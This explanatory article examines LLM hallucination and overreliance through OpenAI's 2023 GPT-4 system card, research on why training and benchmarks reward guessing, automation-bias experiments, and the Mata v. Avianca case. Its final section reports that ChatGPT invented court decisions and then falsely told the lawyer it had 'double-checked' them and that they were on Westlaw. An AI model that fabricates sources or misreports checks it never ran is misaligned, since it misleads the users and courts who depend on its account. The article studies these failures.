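# Hallucination and overreliance: the 2023 warnings in AI model documentation and the courtroom and customer-service failures that followed

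## What do hallucination, overreliance and automation bias mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such a model, and so do many of the assistants that law firms, airlines and shops now use. These programs sometimes state false or unsupported things as if they were true, which engineers call hallucination. Users sometimes fail to notice because of overreliance, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants.

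Hallucination and overreliance both appear among the risks in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023 alongside the GPT-4 model. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, the tests it ran before release and the safeguards it added. Some of these tests are red teaming, in which people try to find a system's faults, and OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to do this for GPT-4. By the time the card came out, both weaknesses had begun to cause trouble in a courtroom and on a company's website.

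### How a model comes to cite a case that does not exist

Developers usually train a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of internet text. In the second, human raters compare its answers, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes the resulting model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write an answer, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

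Suppose a lawyer asks such a program for an American decision about a customer who slipped on a shop's wet floor. It might offer *Harlow v. Brightwater Stores, Inc.*, 512 F.3d 1184 (9th Cir. 2008). No such case exists, but the citation has all the usual parts in the right order: a surname, "v.", a retailer's name, a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of published federal decisions, a page number, a court and a year. The model's training text contained many citations, so each part is a likely continuation of the one before. Unless someone has connected the program to a search tool, it has no list of decisions to consult, and it produces real and invented citations by the same procedure.

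Lawyers use the term "fabricated citation" for a reference to a court decision or other source that does not exist. Misrepresented authority is a different fault, in which the source is real but does not support what the writer cites it for. It can be harder to catch, because a search for the case name finds a real case, which the checker then has to read.

A small test by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, shows the same thing outside the law. They asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title on boosting and online algorithms and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three answers look like references to a real dissertation, but only ChatGPT's has the right university.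 The real dissertation has another title and dates from 2001 at Carnegie Mellon.

Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation" for such errors. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves it for arbitrary answers that change when the question is repeated. OpenAI kept "hallucination" in the GPT-4 card but acknowledged in a footnote that the word makes the model sound too human.

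There is also some evidence about what happens inside a model when it hallucinates. In 2025 the developer Anthropic reported, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that its model Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, recognising a familiar name switches off this refusal. If the name is familiar but the facts are missing, the model answers anyway. That would explain why a model can refuse a question about an obscure person but answer one about a famous person incorrectly. The finding concerns one developer's model, and others may work differently.

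### Open-domain and closed-domain hallucination

OpenAI divided hallucinations by whether the model was working from a given text. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world that isn't based on any particular text. Examples include the wet-floor case above and a shop's chatbot that, without a policy document to draw on, tells a customer the shop accepts returns for 60 days when the limit is 30.

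In a closed-domain hallucination, a model instructed to use only a given text adds something that the text does not contain. A lawyer might ask for a summary of a ruling and get one that includes an award of costs that isn't in the ruling. Or an airline might supply its chatbot with the refund rules, and the chatbot might add a grace period that isn't in them. The added detail counts as a hallucination even if it happens to be true, because the user asked for what is in the document.

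The airline in that example is the deployer, the organisation that provides an AI system to its customers or staff. The deployer is usually a different company from the developer, which made the model, and it decides which documents the chatbot can use.

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies documents by having the model search a collection and write its answer from what it finds. The model that gave the wet-floor answer did no such search. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination but do not consider it a cure. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may still guess. Even when the search finds the right ruling, the model can misstate it, and a court would then receive a misrepresented ruling instead of a fabricated citation.

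### Why training and grading reward a guess

Models repeat some of the many mistakes in their training text. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained in the usual way would still generate errors even if that text were error-free.

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods of the same form. Let the model sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and otherwise as an error. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, and the proof puts a floor under how badly:

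error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of possible errors. For a birthday the fraction is tiny, since one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up. The first stage of training tends to keep this gap small, so for many facts the floor is close to twice the sorting error.

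The minimum error rate depends on the kind of fact. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to pet photographs, where a program can learn to tell cats from dogs but no amount of training will let it work out an animal's birthday. For arbitrary facts like these, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because they appear often in the training text.

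This work did not test case citations, but they look like the same kind of fact. A landmark ruling appears in thousands of documents, while an ordinary trial-court decision may appear once or never. No one can deduce a citation's volume and page number from the facts of the case.

This result covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI argues that the fault is curable because a model can always decline to answer, although the "must" in the 2023 paper's title might suggest otherwise. The second stage could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure.

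According to Kalai and colleagues, the way developers grade their models rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A student taking an exam marked this way should fill in every blank, since even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Hedging, where a model says that it is unsure or may be wrong, earns no extra credit either.

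The effect on the scoreboard is easy to see in figures that OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy, the older model wins, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and a blank scores zero. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

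Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. With GPT-5, correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. Most people who wanted reliable answers would accept that trade, but the safeguard looks harmful if accuracy is the only measure. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models.

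The incentive is real, but how much hallucination it accounts for is less clear. The experiment changed the questions and the scoring but not the training, and OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers choose models, data and methods with these scores in mind. This is a plausible claim about how companies behave, but the mathematics does not prove it.

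### Overreliance, automation bias and underreliance

An invented citation does little harm until somebody relies on it. OpenAI wrote that overreliance can lead to "unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight", and that people may use a model in fields where they lack the expertise to spot its errors. This matters in court because a lawyer can look a case up in a legal database, but a self-represented litigant (someone without a lawyer) may have no access to one and little idea how to read the results.

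Overreliance is hard to identify because it means too much trust, which is a state of mind, and a judge or an experimenter usually sees only that an error got through. People can also miss errors because they are in a hurry or unable to check, so a missed error does not by itself show that someone trusted the machine too much.

Psychologists were studying this behaviour long before chatbots, mostly in aviation and other work where people monitor automatic equipment. They call it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The standard definition comes from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes it in full. The definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as when a lawyer files the case that the chatbot supplied.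 An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a lawyer asks a chatbot to check a draft and leaves in a case that a higher court has since overruled because the chatbot did not object to it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of its design. Eighty students "flew" a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid was good but imperfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

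Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though correct instruments were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about modern cockpit design.

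Researchers have since tried to explain why this happens. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to complacency, meaning slack monitoring, in a 2010 review that *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* draws on. They saw attention as central to both. People tend to choose whatever takes the least effort, especially when they are busy.

It is debatable how far the simulator results apply to chatbots. The students had only to glance at another part of the screen, while a lawyer has to leave the chatbot, open a database and read. Checking therefore takes more effort, so lawyers might do less of it. A chatbot's answer also comes without a gauge that contradicts it. The wording may matter too. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation saves the reader the work of thinking up an alternative, which makes uncritical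 acceptance more likely. On the other hand, lawyers have a professional duty and a reputation to protect, unlike students earning course credit. Experiments with professionals who use AI are a better guide.

Over all 100 events in the simulator, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. Students who ignored it altogether would have lost that advantage. Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting or ignoring a system's advice when it is right. One source of it, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, is that people expect automation to be flawless and so underestimate a system that errs occasionally. The aid in Skitka's study was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. The students put its reliability at about 82%, yet still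 followed most of its wrong instructions.

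## What did the 2023 documents warn of, and on what evidence?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after about six months of safety work. Its system card covers twelve kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to effects on jobs. Hallucination comes first and overreliance last, and the two sections together fill about two pages. In them, OpenAI admitted that the model makes mistakes and described how people would respond to those mistakes, which readers can now compare with what people did.

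### Eight claims to check

In the two sections, OpenAI made these claims about GPT-4 and its users:

1. The model makes up facts and then doubles down on them.
2. It is more convincing than earlier GPT models, because of its authoritative tone or because the false statement sits among detailed and accurate ones.
3. People who use it outside their own expertise will find its mistakes hard to identify.
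4. Hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find a model right about things they know will trust it about things they don't.
5. Overreliance probably increases with a model's capability and reach, as mistakes become harder to detect and people challenge the answers less.
6. Users who depend on the model may fail to develop new skills, or may lose important ones.
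7. Hedging may itself encourage overreliance, because users come to trust a model that seems cautious.
8. Users may pay less attention to the model's hedges and refusals as time goes on.

OpenAI also worried that hallucinations would lower the quality of information in general, but it gave no way of telling whether that had happened.

Some of the eight claims are easier to check than others. A saved conversation shows whether a model insisted on an invented fact. Loss of skill takes years to appear, and to measure it a researcher would have to know how skilled the person was at the start. OpenAI also worded most of the claims with "can", "may" or "likely", which makes them harder to test. For example, one user's behavior can't settle the claim that users may grow careless.

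The claim about reach is nearly true by arithmetic. If twice as many people use a model, roughly twice as many will trust it too much, even if the average user is just as careful. Showing that the average user becomes less careful as models improve would require evidence.

OpenAI's claim about truthfulness could mean either that each remaining error is more likely to do harm or that total harm rises, and OpenAI did not distinguish between the two. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, and its users catch 15 and miss 5. A better model gives only 10 wrong answers, but its users have become less careful, so they catch 6 and miss 4. Users are now more likely to miss any single error (40% against 25%), but they are better off overall. If they had caught only 3, they would have missed 7 and been worse off with the better model. Because the error rate halved in this example, the total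 number of missed errors rises only if the share that users miss more than doubles.

The claim about doubling down matters most to someone who checks an answer by asking the model whether it is sure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which has the system card attached, also mentions the opposite fault, that GPT-4 can be too gullible and accept obviously false statements from a user. If a model sometimes repeats its own errors and sometimes accepts the user's, its reply to "are you sure?" is poor evidence of whether the answer is correct, whether that reply is yes or no.

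### What OpenAI measured

Most of the published evidence concerns the model, not its users. To test open-domain hallucination, OpenAI collected real-world material flagged as untrue, reviewed it and, where possible, built a factual set to judge new answers against. To test closed-domain hallucination, it used human evaluators and instructed GPT-4 itself to classify answers. It compared the launch version of GPT-4 with the latest version of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT until then. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations.

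These improvements are large, but they don't measure how often the model gives false answers in ordinary use. The 19-point gain comes from nine internal tests that OpenAI designed adversarially, with questions meant to elicit mistakes. A perfect score would mean that every answer agreed with what a human considered ideal. A lawyer asking an ordinary question might get a false answer less often than these tests suggest, or more often if the subject is obscure. Because OpenAI kept the tests internal, nobody outside the company could repeat them to check.

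OpenAI also used a public test, TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with false answers that many people find appealing. In one example, the model has to give the surname of an American guitarist and singer named Elvis whose father was an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but Presley's father was not an actor, and the answer is Perkins. According to OpenAI, its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on this test from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

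The improvement came almost entirely from the second stage of training. OpenAI reported that before that stage, GPT-4 was only slightly better at TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5. This suggests that a developer can train a model to be more truthful without making it bigger. However, OpenAI added in a footnote that it had not checked whether the second-stage training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could come from training on the test questions.

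Even a clean result on TruthfulQA would reveal little about invented court cases. OpenAI ran it as a multiple-choice test, so the model picked from prewritten answers. The false answers are also popular mistakes, while a fabricated citation is usually one that nobody believed before the model produced it.

According to the technical report, the second stage of OpenAI's training made GPT-4 better at avoiding popular falsehoods but also made its confidence a poorer guide to its errors. After the first stage, GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which it gave an 80% probability would be right. OpenAI tested calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and found that the second stage made it significantly worse. This is only indirect evidence about hedging, because the probability a model gives to option B is different from a sentence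 saying "I'm not certain". But a model can hedge in the right places only if something inside it separates its good answers from its bad ones.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use in licensing lawyers. OpenAI reported that this was around the 90th percentile of test takers, compared with around the 10th for GPT-3.5. The exam doesn't require candidates to search a database for precedents, so the score is little evidence that the model can supply real ones, but it could lead a lawyer to assume that it can. OpenAI had described that risk in the claim about truthfulness, which appeared in the same document as the exam result.

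### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to hallucinate less

For the second stage of training, OpenAI builds a reward model, a separate program that stands in for human raters by predicting which of several answers they would prefer. To reduce hallucination, OpenAI therefore needed pairs of answers in which one was more accurate than the other, and it obtained them in two ways.

For open-domain hallucination, OpenAI started with ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and collected additional labeled comparisons. User flags leave out the errors people don't notice, which are the ones that matter for overreliance. Someone who believes an invented ruling is real has no reason to report it, so the most convincing hallucinations are probably the scarcest in this kind of data.

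For closed-domain hallucination, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce the pairs itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to list all the hallucinations. If it lists none, there is nothing to correct.
3. GPT-4 receives the list as well, and rewrites the answer without the hallucinations.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds nothing wrong, OpenAI keeps the old and new answers as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

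If the airline chatbot added a grace period to the refund rules, GPT-4 would compare the answer with the rules in the second step and list the grace period as an addition. In the third step, GPT-4 would delete the grace period from the answer. The original and edited answers would then be used to train the reward model to score the edited one higher.

The weakness is that GPT-4 writes the answer, finds the faults and approves the correction. OpenAI disclosed this by describing the new answers as free of hallucinations "according to GPT-4". Any invented detail that the model misses will remain in the revised answer. The method makes more sense for closed-domain work, where the answer can be compared with a source text, than for case law, where GPT-4 would have to check whether a precedent exists using the same memory that produced it.

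### The evidence about people

There is much less evidence that users would trust GPT-4 too much. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting its 50-odd outside experts, from fields including law, healthcare, education and human-computer interaction. It acknowledged that they were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that their work was not a comprehensive evaluation. Experts can also often tell when an answer is wrong, while the people most at risk from overreliance can't, so expert testing is useful for finding a model's errors but can't show how many ordinary users would notice them.

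The sections on hallucination and overreliance reported no test of legal citations, although lawyers were among the testers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said it expected GPT-4 to affect legal services over time, but it discussed this as an effect on jobs. Neither section said that a model that makes up facts might also make up legal cases, though a reader in March 2023 could have inferred it.

In mid-2023, Dowden's *ChatGPT 'Hallucinates' and Other Conclusions from OpenAI's Paper on Safety Concerns* summarised the card for clients of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Its illustrations include a request for a legal argument, to which ChatGPT replied with complete citations to case law that did not exist. The example is a fair application of the warning and was easy to read into the card afterwards, but it is not in OpenAI's two sections.

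OpenAI gave no numbers in the section on overreliance, not even for how many users accepted a false answer or how many looked one up. It was apparently studying the problem, because the credits in the technical report name an employee who led evaluations of "economic impact & overreliance", but the section includes no figures from those evaluations.

OpenAI cited a single source, the Microsoft report *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), for its claim that users will challenge a model less as their trust grows. The report reviewed about 60 papers from several research fields. Passi and Vorvoreanu were concerned that policymakers' calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures, and that overreliance undermines that defence. A review of this size is respectable support for a general tendency, and it fits what Skitka and colleagues saw in their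 flight simulator. But it came out before ChatGPT, so none of the papers could have studied people using ChatGPT or GPT-4.

The claim that hedging encourages overreliance is the most surprising of the eight, and the hardest to assess from what OpenAI published. OpenAI cited "some of our early studies" but did not describe who took part, what they did or how large the effect was. If a model hedges some of its answers, users may assume that it hedges whenever it could be wrong, and treat every answer without a warning as safe. OpenAI noted that this assumption would be false, since the model is not always accurate about its limitations. Later experiments would be needed to establish whether hedging has this effect.

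OpenAI offered no evidence for its warning about the loss of skills. It also gave no measurements showing that GPT-4 doubles down on errors or sounds more convincing than its predecessors, although its testers were well placed to observe both. These warnings were informed guesses and reasonable to publish, but a law firm or an airline could not have used them to estimate how often problems would occur.

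### The safeguards and who was supposed to act

Apart from the training already described, OpenAI listed two existing safeguards against overreliance: documentation, and hedging language in the model's answers. It wrote that more was necessary, and that success "especially depends on downstream interventions by developers". By developers it meant companies that build products on its models, including deployers such as an airline that puts GPT-4 into its own chatbot. It recommended that these companies:

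- give users detailed documentation on what the system can and can't do;
- explain how to get the best performance from it;
- avoid misleading claims about it, including any suggestion that it is human;
- consider how changes to its style, tone or apparent personality might affect users;
- tell users that it is important to evaluate the output critically.

Nearly all of this is advice about communication. A company could follow every item, including telling customers to be critical, and still show them a false refund policy. The technical report has firmer advice for high-stakes uses, for which OpenAI suggested human review, giving the model additional context, or not using it at all. At least some lawyers saw this advice early. The law firm Morrison Foerster repeated the three suggestions in a client briefing on the launch, *GPT-4 Release*, along with a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg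 Brockman, that GPT-4 works best alongside people who check its work.

The emphasis on other companies also leaves out the important case of people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI is then both developer and deployer, so its recommendations to developers apply to itself. A lawyer using ChatGPT for research has only OpenAI's notices and the lawyer's own checking to guard against errors. Dowden complained that the card shifted responsibility to developers and left users to tell fact from fiction, which is hard when the fiction is so detailed. The complaint is somewhat unfair to the work OpenAI did on training, but it accurately describes who would have to deal with the remaining errors.

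One of OpenAI's changes to tackle overreliance was to make GPT-4 stricter about refusing requests that break its content rules and more willing to answer the rest, partly to stop users from disregarding refusals. This seems to have little to do with the problem. It might help with requests for something dangerous, but a request for legal precedents about wet floors breaks no rule, so the model would answer it, and the user would be no more likely to check the result.

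OpenAI's instructions for grading legal and medical answers raise a more serious difficulty. During training, a copy of GPT-4 graded answers against a written rubric. To pass, an answer had to include a disclaimer such as "I am not a lawyer", use conditional wording such as "you could", and encourage the user to consult a professional. It could not tell the user outright what to do. In the appendix's example, the grader fails a piece of medical advice because it lacks a disclaimer and its wording is too definite.

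The rubric also rules out erroneous answers, but the grader had only the answer, the rubric and sometimes the user's prompt. Without a database of cases, it could reliably detect a disclaimer but not a fake precedent. So OpenAI was training GPT-4 to sound cautious on legal questions, while warning in the same card that a cautious manner might lead people to trust it too much. There may have been no better option, since giving legal advice with no caution would hardly be an improvement, but this safeguard depends on users taking the disclaimer as a reason to check.

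### What Meta and Anthropic published that year

Meta published the paper *Llama 2* in July 2023 with its model of the same name, which other companies could download and build on. The paper's limitations section acknowledges a "propensity towards hallucinations" as one of several well-known faults of language models. It also mentions the risk of non-factual output "such as unqualified advice", a category that covers medical, financial and legal matters. The section does not discuss users who trust the model too much.

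Meta had more red teamers than OpenAI, with over 350 people, including legal specialists. For a separate evaluation, Meta collected about 2,000 prompts intended to provoke unsafe answers. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. The chat version of Llama 2 had relatively more violations for unqualified advice than for the other two categories, crime and hateful or harmful content, although the rate was still low. One reason was that the model sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional".

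This has the same drawback as OpenAI's rubric, in that both companies' tests judged the safety of legal advice partly by its wording. Sound legal information could count as a violation for lacking a disclaimer. An invented precedent with a disclaimer might well have passed, since the raters were looking for safety violations and the scale put other faults in a separate class.

*Llama 2* also reports TruthfulQA results, but they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Meta's researchers had the models write their own answers and counted those that were both truthful and informative, while OpenAI's figure is for multiple choice. On the written test, fine-tuning raised the score of Meta's largest model from about 50% to 64%, and ChatGPT scored 78%. OpenAI reported about 60% for the newer GPT-4, but the difference does not show that ChatGPT was more truthful. Anyone comparing the published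 numbers in 2023 to choose the safest model could easily have got the order wrong.

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 late in 2023. In an appendix to the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic described the new features and reported a few updated evaluations of the model's honesty.

The same appendix warns about long documents. Claude 2.1 could take in about 150,000 words at once, but Anthropic had found that models working with that much text sometimes missed information in the middle. This fault is different from hallucination and could be even harder for a user to notice. For example, someone who asks for every termination clause in a long contract may get a list of real clauses that leaves one out.

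Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from 2024, is more direct about professional work. It advises against using the models on their own in high-stakes situations, and says that Claude could support a lawyer or doctor but should not replace one.

### OpenAI's rule on legal advice

OpenAI already had rules on legal advice when GPT-4 came out. Its *Usage policies* (2023), which survive in a third party's copy, are dated 15 February, a month before the system card, and the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025) confirms a revision on that day. The 2023 policies applied to everyone who used OpenAI's models, and they prohibited the unauthorised practice of law and "tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information". Consumer products in the legal industry also had to carry a disclaimer saying that they used AI and explaining its possible limitations. A later version of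 the policies required both professional review and disclosure for tailored legal advice.

OpenAI's 2023 policies required every chatbot to disclose that it was an AI system, but they required an explanation of its limitations only for medical, financial and legal products, for news, and "where else warranted". Although a model can misstate a refund rule as easily as a point of law, the policies treated this danger as specific to certain professions. An airline or a shop could reasonably have concluded that it did not need to warn customers about false answers.

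Enforcement depended largely on OpenAI noticing a problem. It had not required companies to register their applications since November 2022, and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. If it found a violation, it could ask for changes, or suspend or end the customer's access. Monitoring might detect a website that offers legal advice to the public, but it seems unlikely to show whether a lawyer had read the cases in a particular answer.

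A lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents was probably not breaking the rule, since the policy left the reviewing to a qualified person and the lawyer was one.

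## What happened in Mata v. Avianca?

On 27 August 2019, Roberto Mata was flying from El Salvador to New York when a metal serving cart hit his left knee. He sued the airline, Avianca, and the case became widely known because his lawyers filed fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The main source is Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, issued on 22 June 2023, which draws on the lawyers' sworn testimony and a record of the ChatGPT prompts.

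### Why the lawyer turned to ChatGPT

The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata first sued in July 2020, well within that limit, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May, which automatically halted lawsuits against it. The two sides agreed to drop the first suit, and Mata filed a new one in February 2022, about five months after the two-year limit had passed. In January 2023, Avianca asked Castel to dismiss it. Mata's lawyers needed to show either that New York's three-year limit applied or that the bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit, which lawyers call tolling.

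Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did the research. He had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts by his own account. He was not admitted to practise in Castel's federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. The firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the best-known legal databases, and used a cheaper one called Fastcase. A billing error had cut off most of the firm's access to federal cases, according to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief later filed in defence of Schwartz and the firm. Schwartz then tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

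Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy tolled the time limit for suing. ChatGPT discussed the law in general terms and said that the bankruptcy did toll the limit, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT produced them. He did not ask whether the argument was right in any of the research prompts that Castel quotes.

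Schwartz's argument was probably wrong. When Castel ruled on Mata's claim, he held that the two-year limit is a strict condition that a bankruptcy does not pause, according to Lexplug's case summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. A database search for supporting decisions might therefore have found nothing, which would have been useful for Schwartz to know. ChatGPT could give him an empty result only by declining to answer.

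### The filing of 1 March 2023

LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023) relies most heavily on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It quotes the court at length as agreeing that a bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's time limit, which Mata's lawyers needed to show. It also quotes *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at length for the same result under an older treaty, the Warsaw Convention.

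A careful reader might have become suspicious even without a database. The filing describes *Shaboon v. Egyptair* and *Peterson v. Iran Air* in nearly identical sentences, with Illinois changed to Washington. Two other cases both concern a flight from Amsterdam to Atlanta. In one of them, *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, a Texas court takes the case partly because the passenger was injured in Texas, even though Texas is not on that route.

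LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. He later testified that he had read it for flow and grammar and had not looked at any of the decisions. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

### Avianca's reply and the affidavit of 25 April

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. They wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points Mata's side cited them for. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, quotes the reply at length. The lawyers reported that they had found no trace of *Varghese* or anything resembling it. The only *Zicherman* they could find was a 1996 Supreme Court decision, which did not address the time limit.

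LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but testified that he still assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere, and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. He also admitted that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. Castel could not tell from the testimony whether Schwartz had searched before the March filing or only before the next one.

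The judge's own search also failed to find several of the cases. On 11 April, he ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight decisions, and he added *Zicherman* a day later. LoDuca asked for another week, saying he was on vacation. Schwartz was actually the one away, and LoDuca admitted at the hearing that he had known the statement was untrue.

On 25 April, LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with eight of the nine decisions attached. Two were real decisions that Schwartz had printed from Fastcase. He got the other six by going back to ChatGPT for copies, as Maulsby and colleagues acknowledged. The affidavit stated that the texts might be incomplete because they were only what an "online database" made available, but did not name the database. Willison noticed a down arrow from ChatGPT's screen in five of the attachments. LoDuca stated that he could not find the ninth decision,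 *Zicherman*, although he had quoted a long passage from it in March.

### The invented Varghese decision

The text of *Varghese* submitted to the court looks like a ruling at first glance. It has a docket number (the court's file number) and names a panel of three real judges. Two of them sit on the Eleventh Circuit and the third sits on a different appeals court, which is unusual but possible, because federal judges sometimes sit on other courts as visitors.

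The story contradicts itself. It begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but the plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, whom the airline refused to let board an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one kind of bankruptcy and is later said to be in another, and the airline also goes bankrupt in China. The decision stops without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

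The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. Its docket number belongs to an immigration-style caption, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and its page number falls inside a decision of another court. The authorities that *Varghese* itself cites are also unreliable, in several different ways:

| Cited in *Varghese* | What Castel found |
|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | No such case; *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* is on that page |
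| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 | No such case there; the real *Zicherman* concerns damages for a relative's death |
| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 | Real case, correctly cited, but about penalties for lawyers' misconduct |
| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 | Real case, correctly cited, but without the words quoted |

*Holliday* is a fabricated citation, while *Rimstat* and *El Al* are real cases that were misrepresented. The 1 March filing also misrepresented authority. Only one of the real decisions it cited fully supported the point made, and one other partly did.

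The other invented rulings also contained errors. *Petersen v. Iran Air* (spelled differently in the affidavit) confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. *Miller v. United Airlines* applies a treaty on international flights to the real crash of a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs.

### What ChatGPT answered when Schwartz asked

On 4 May, Castel wrote that six of the decisions appeared to be bogus and ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz made the first admission three weeks later in his *Affidavit* (2023), where he took the blame for not confirming what ChatGPT had given him. He wrote that he had been "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false".

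He attached phone screenshots showing that he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT said it was, and when he asked for the source, it apologised for the confusion and said that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He also asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were real too.

Willison pointed out that ChatGPT could not have double-checked anything. People often reply "Yes, I checked" when asked if they are sure, so a program that predicts text is likely to produce the same reply.

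The screenshots are undated, and Schwartz gave two accounts of them. In May, he cited them as evidence that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases. In a declaration on 6 June, he said he had asked only after the 4 May order, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake. If the June account is true, these answers did not influence either filing. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

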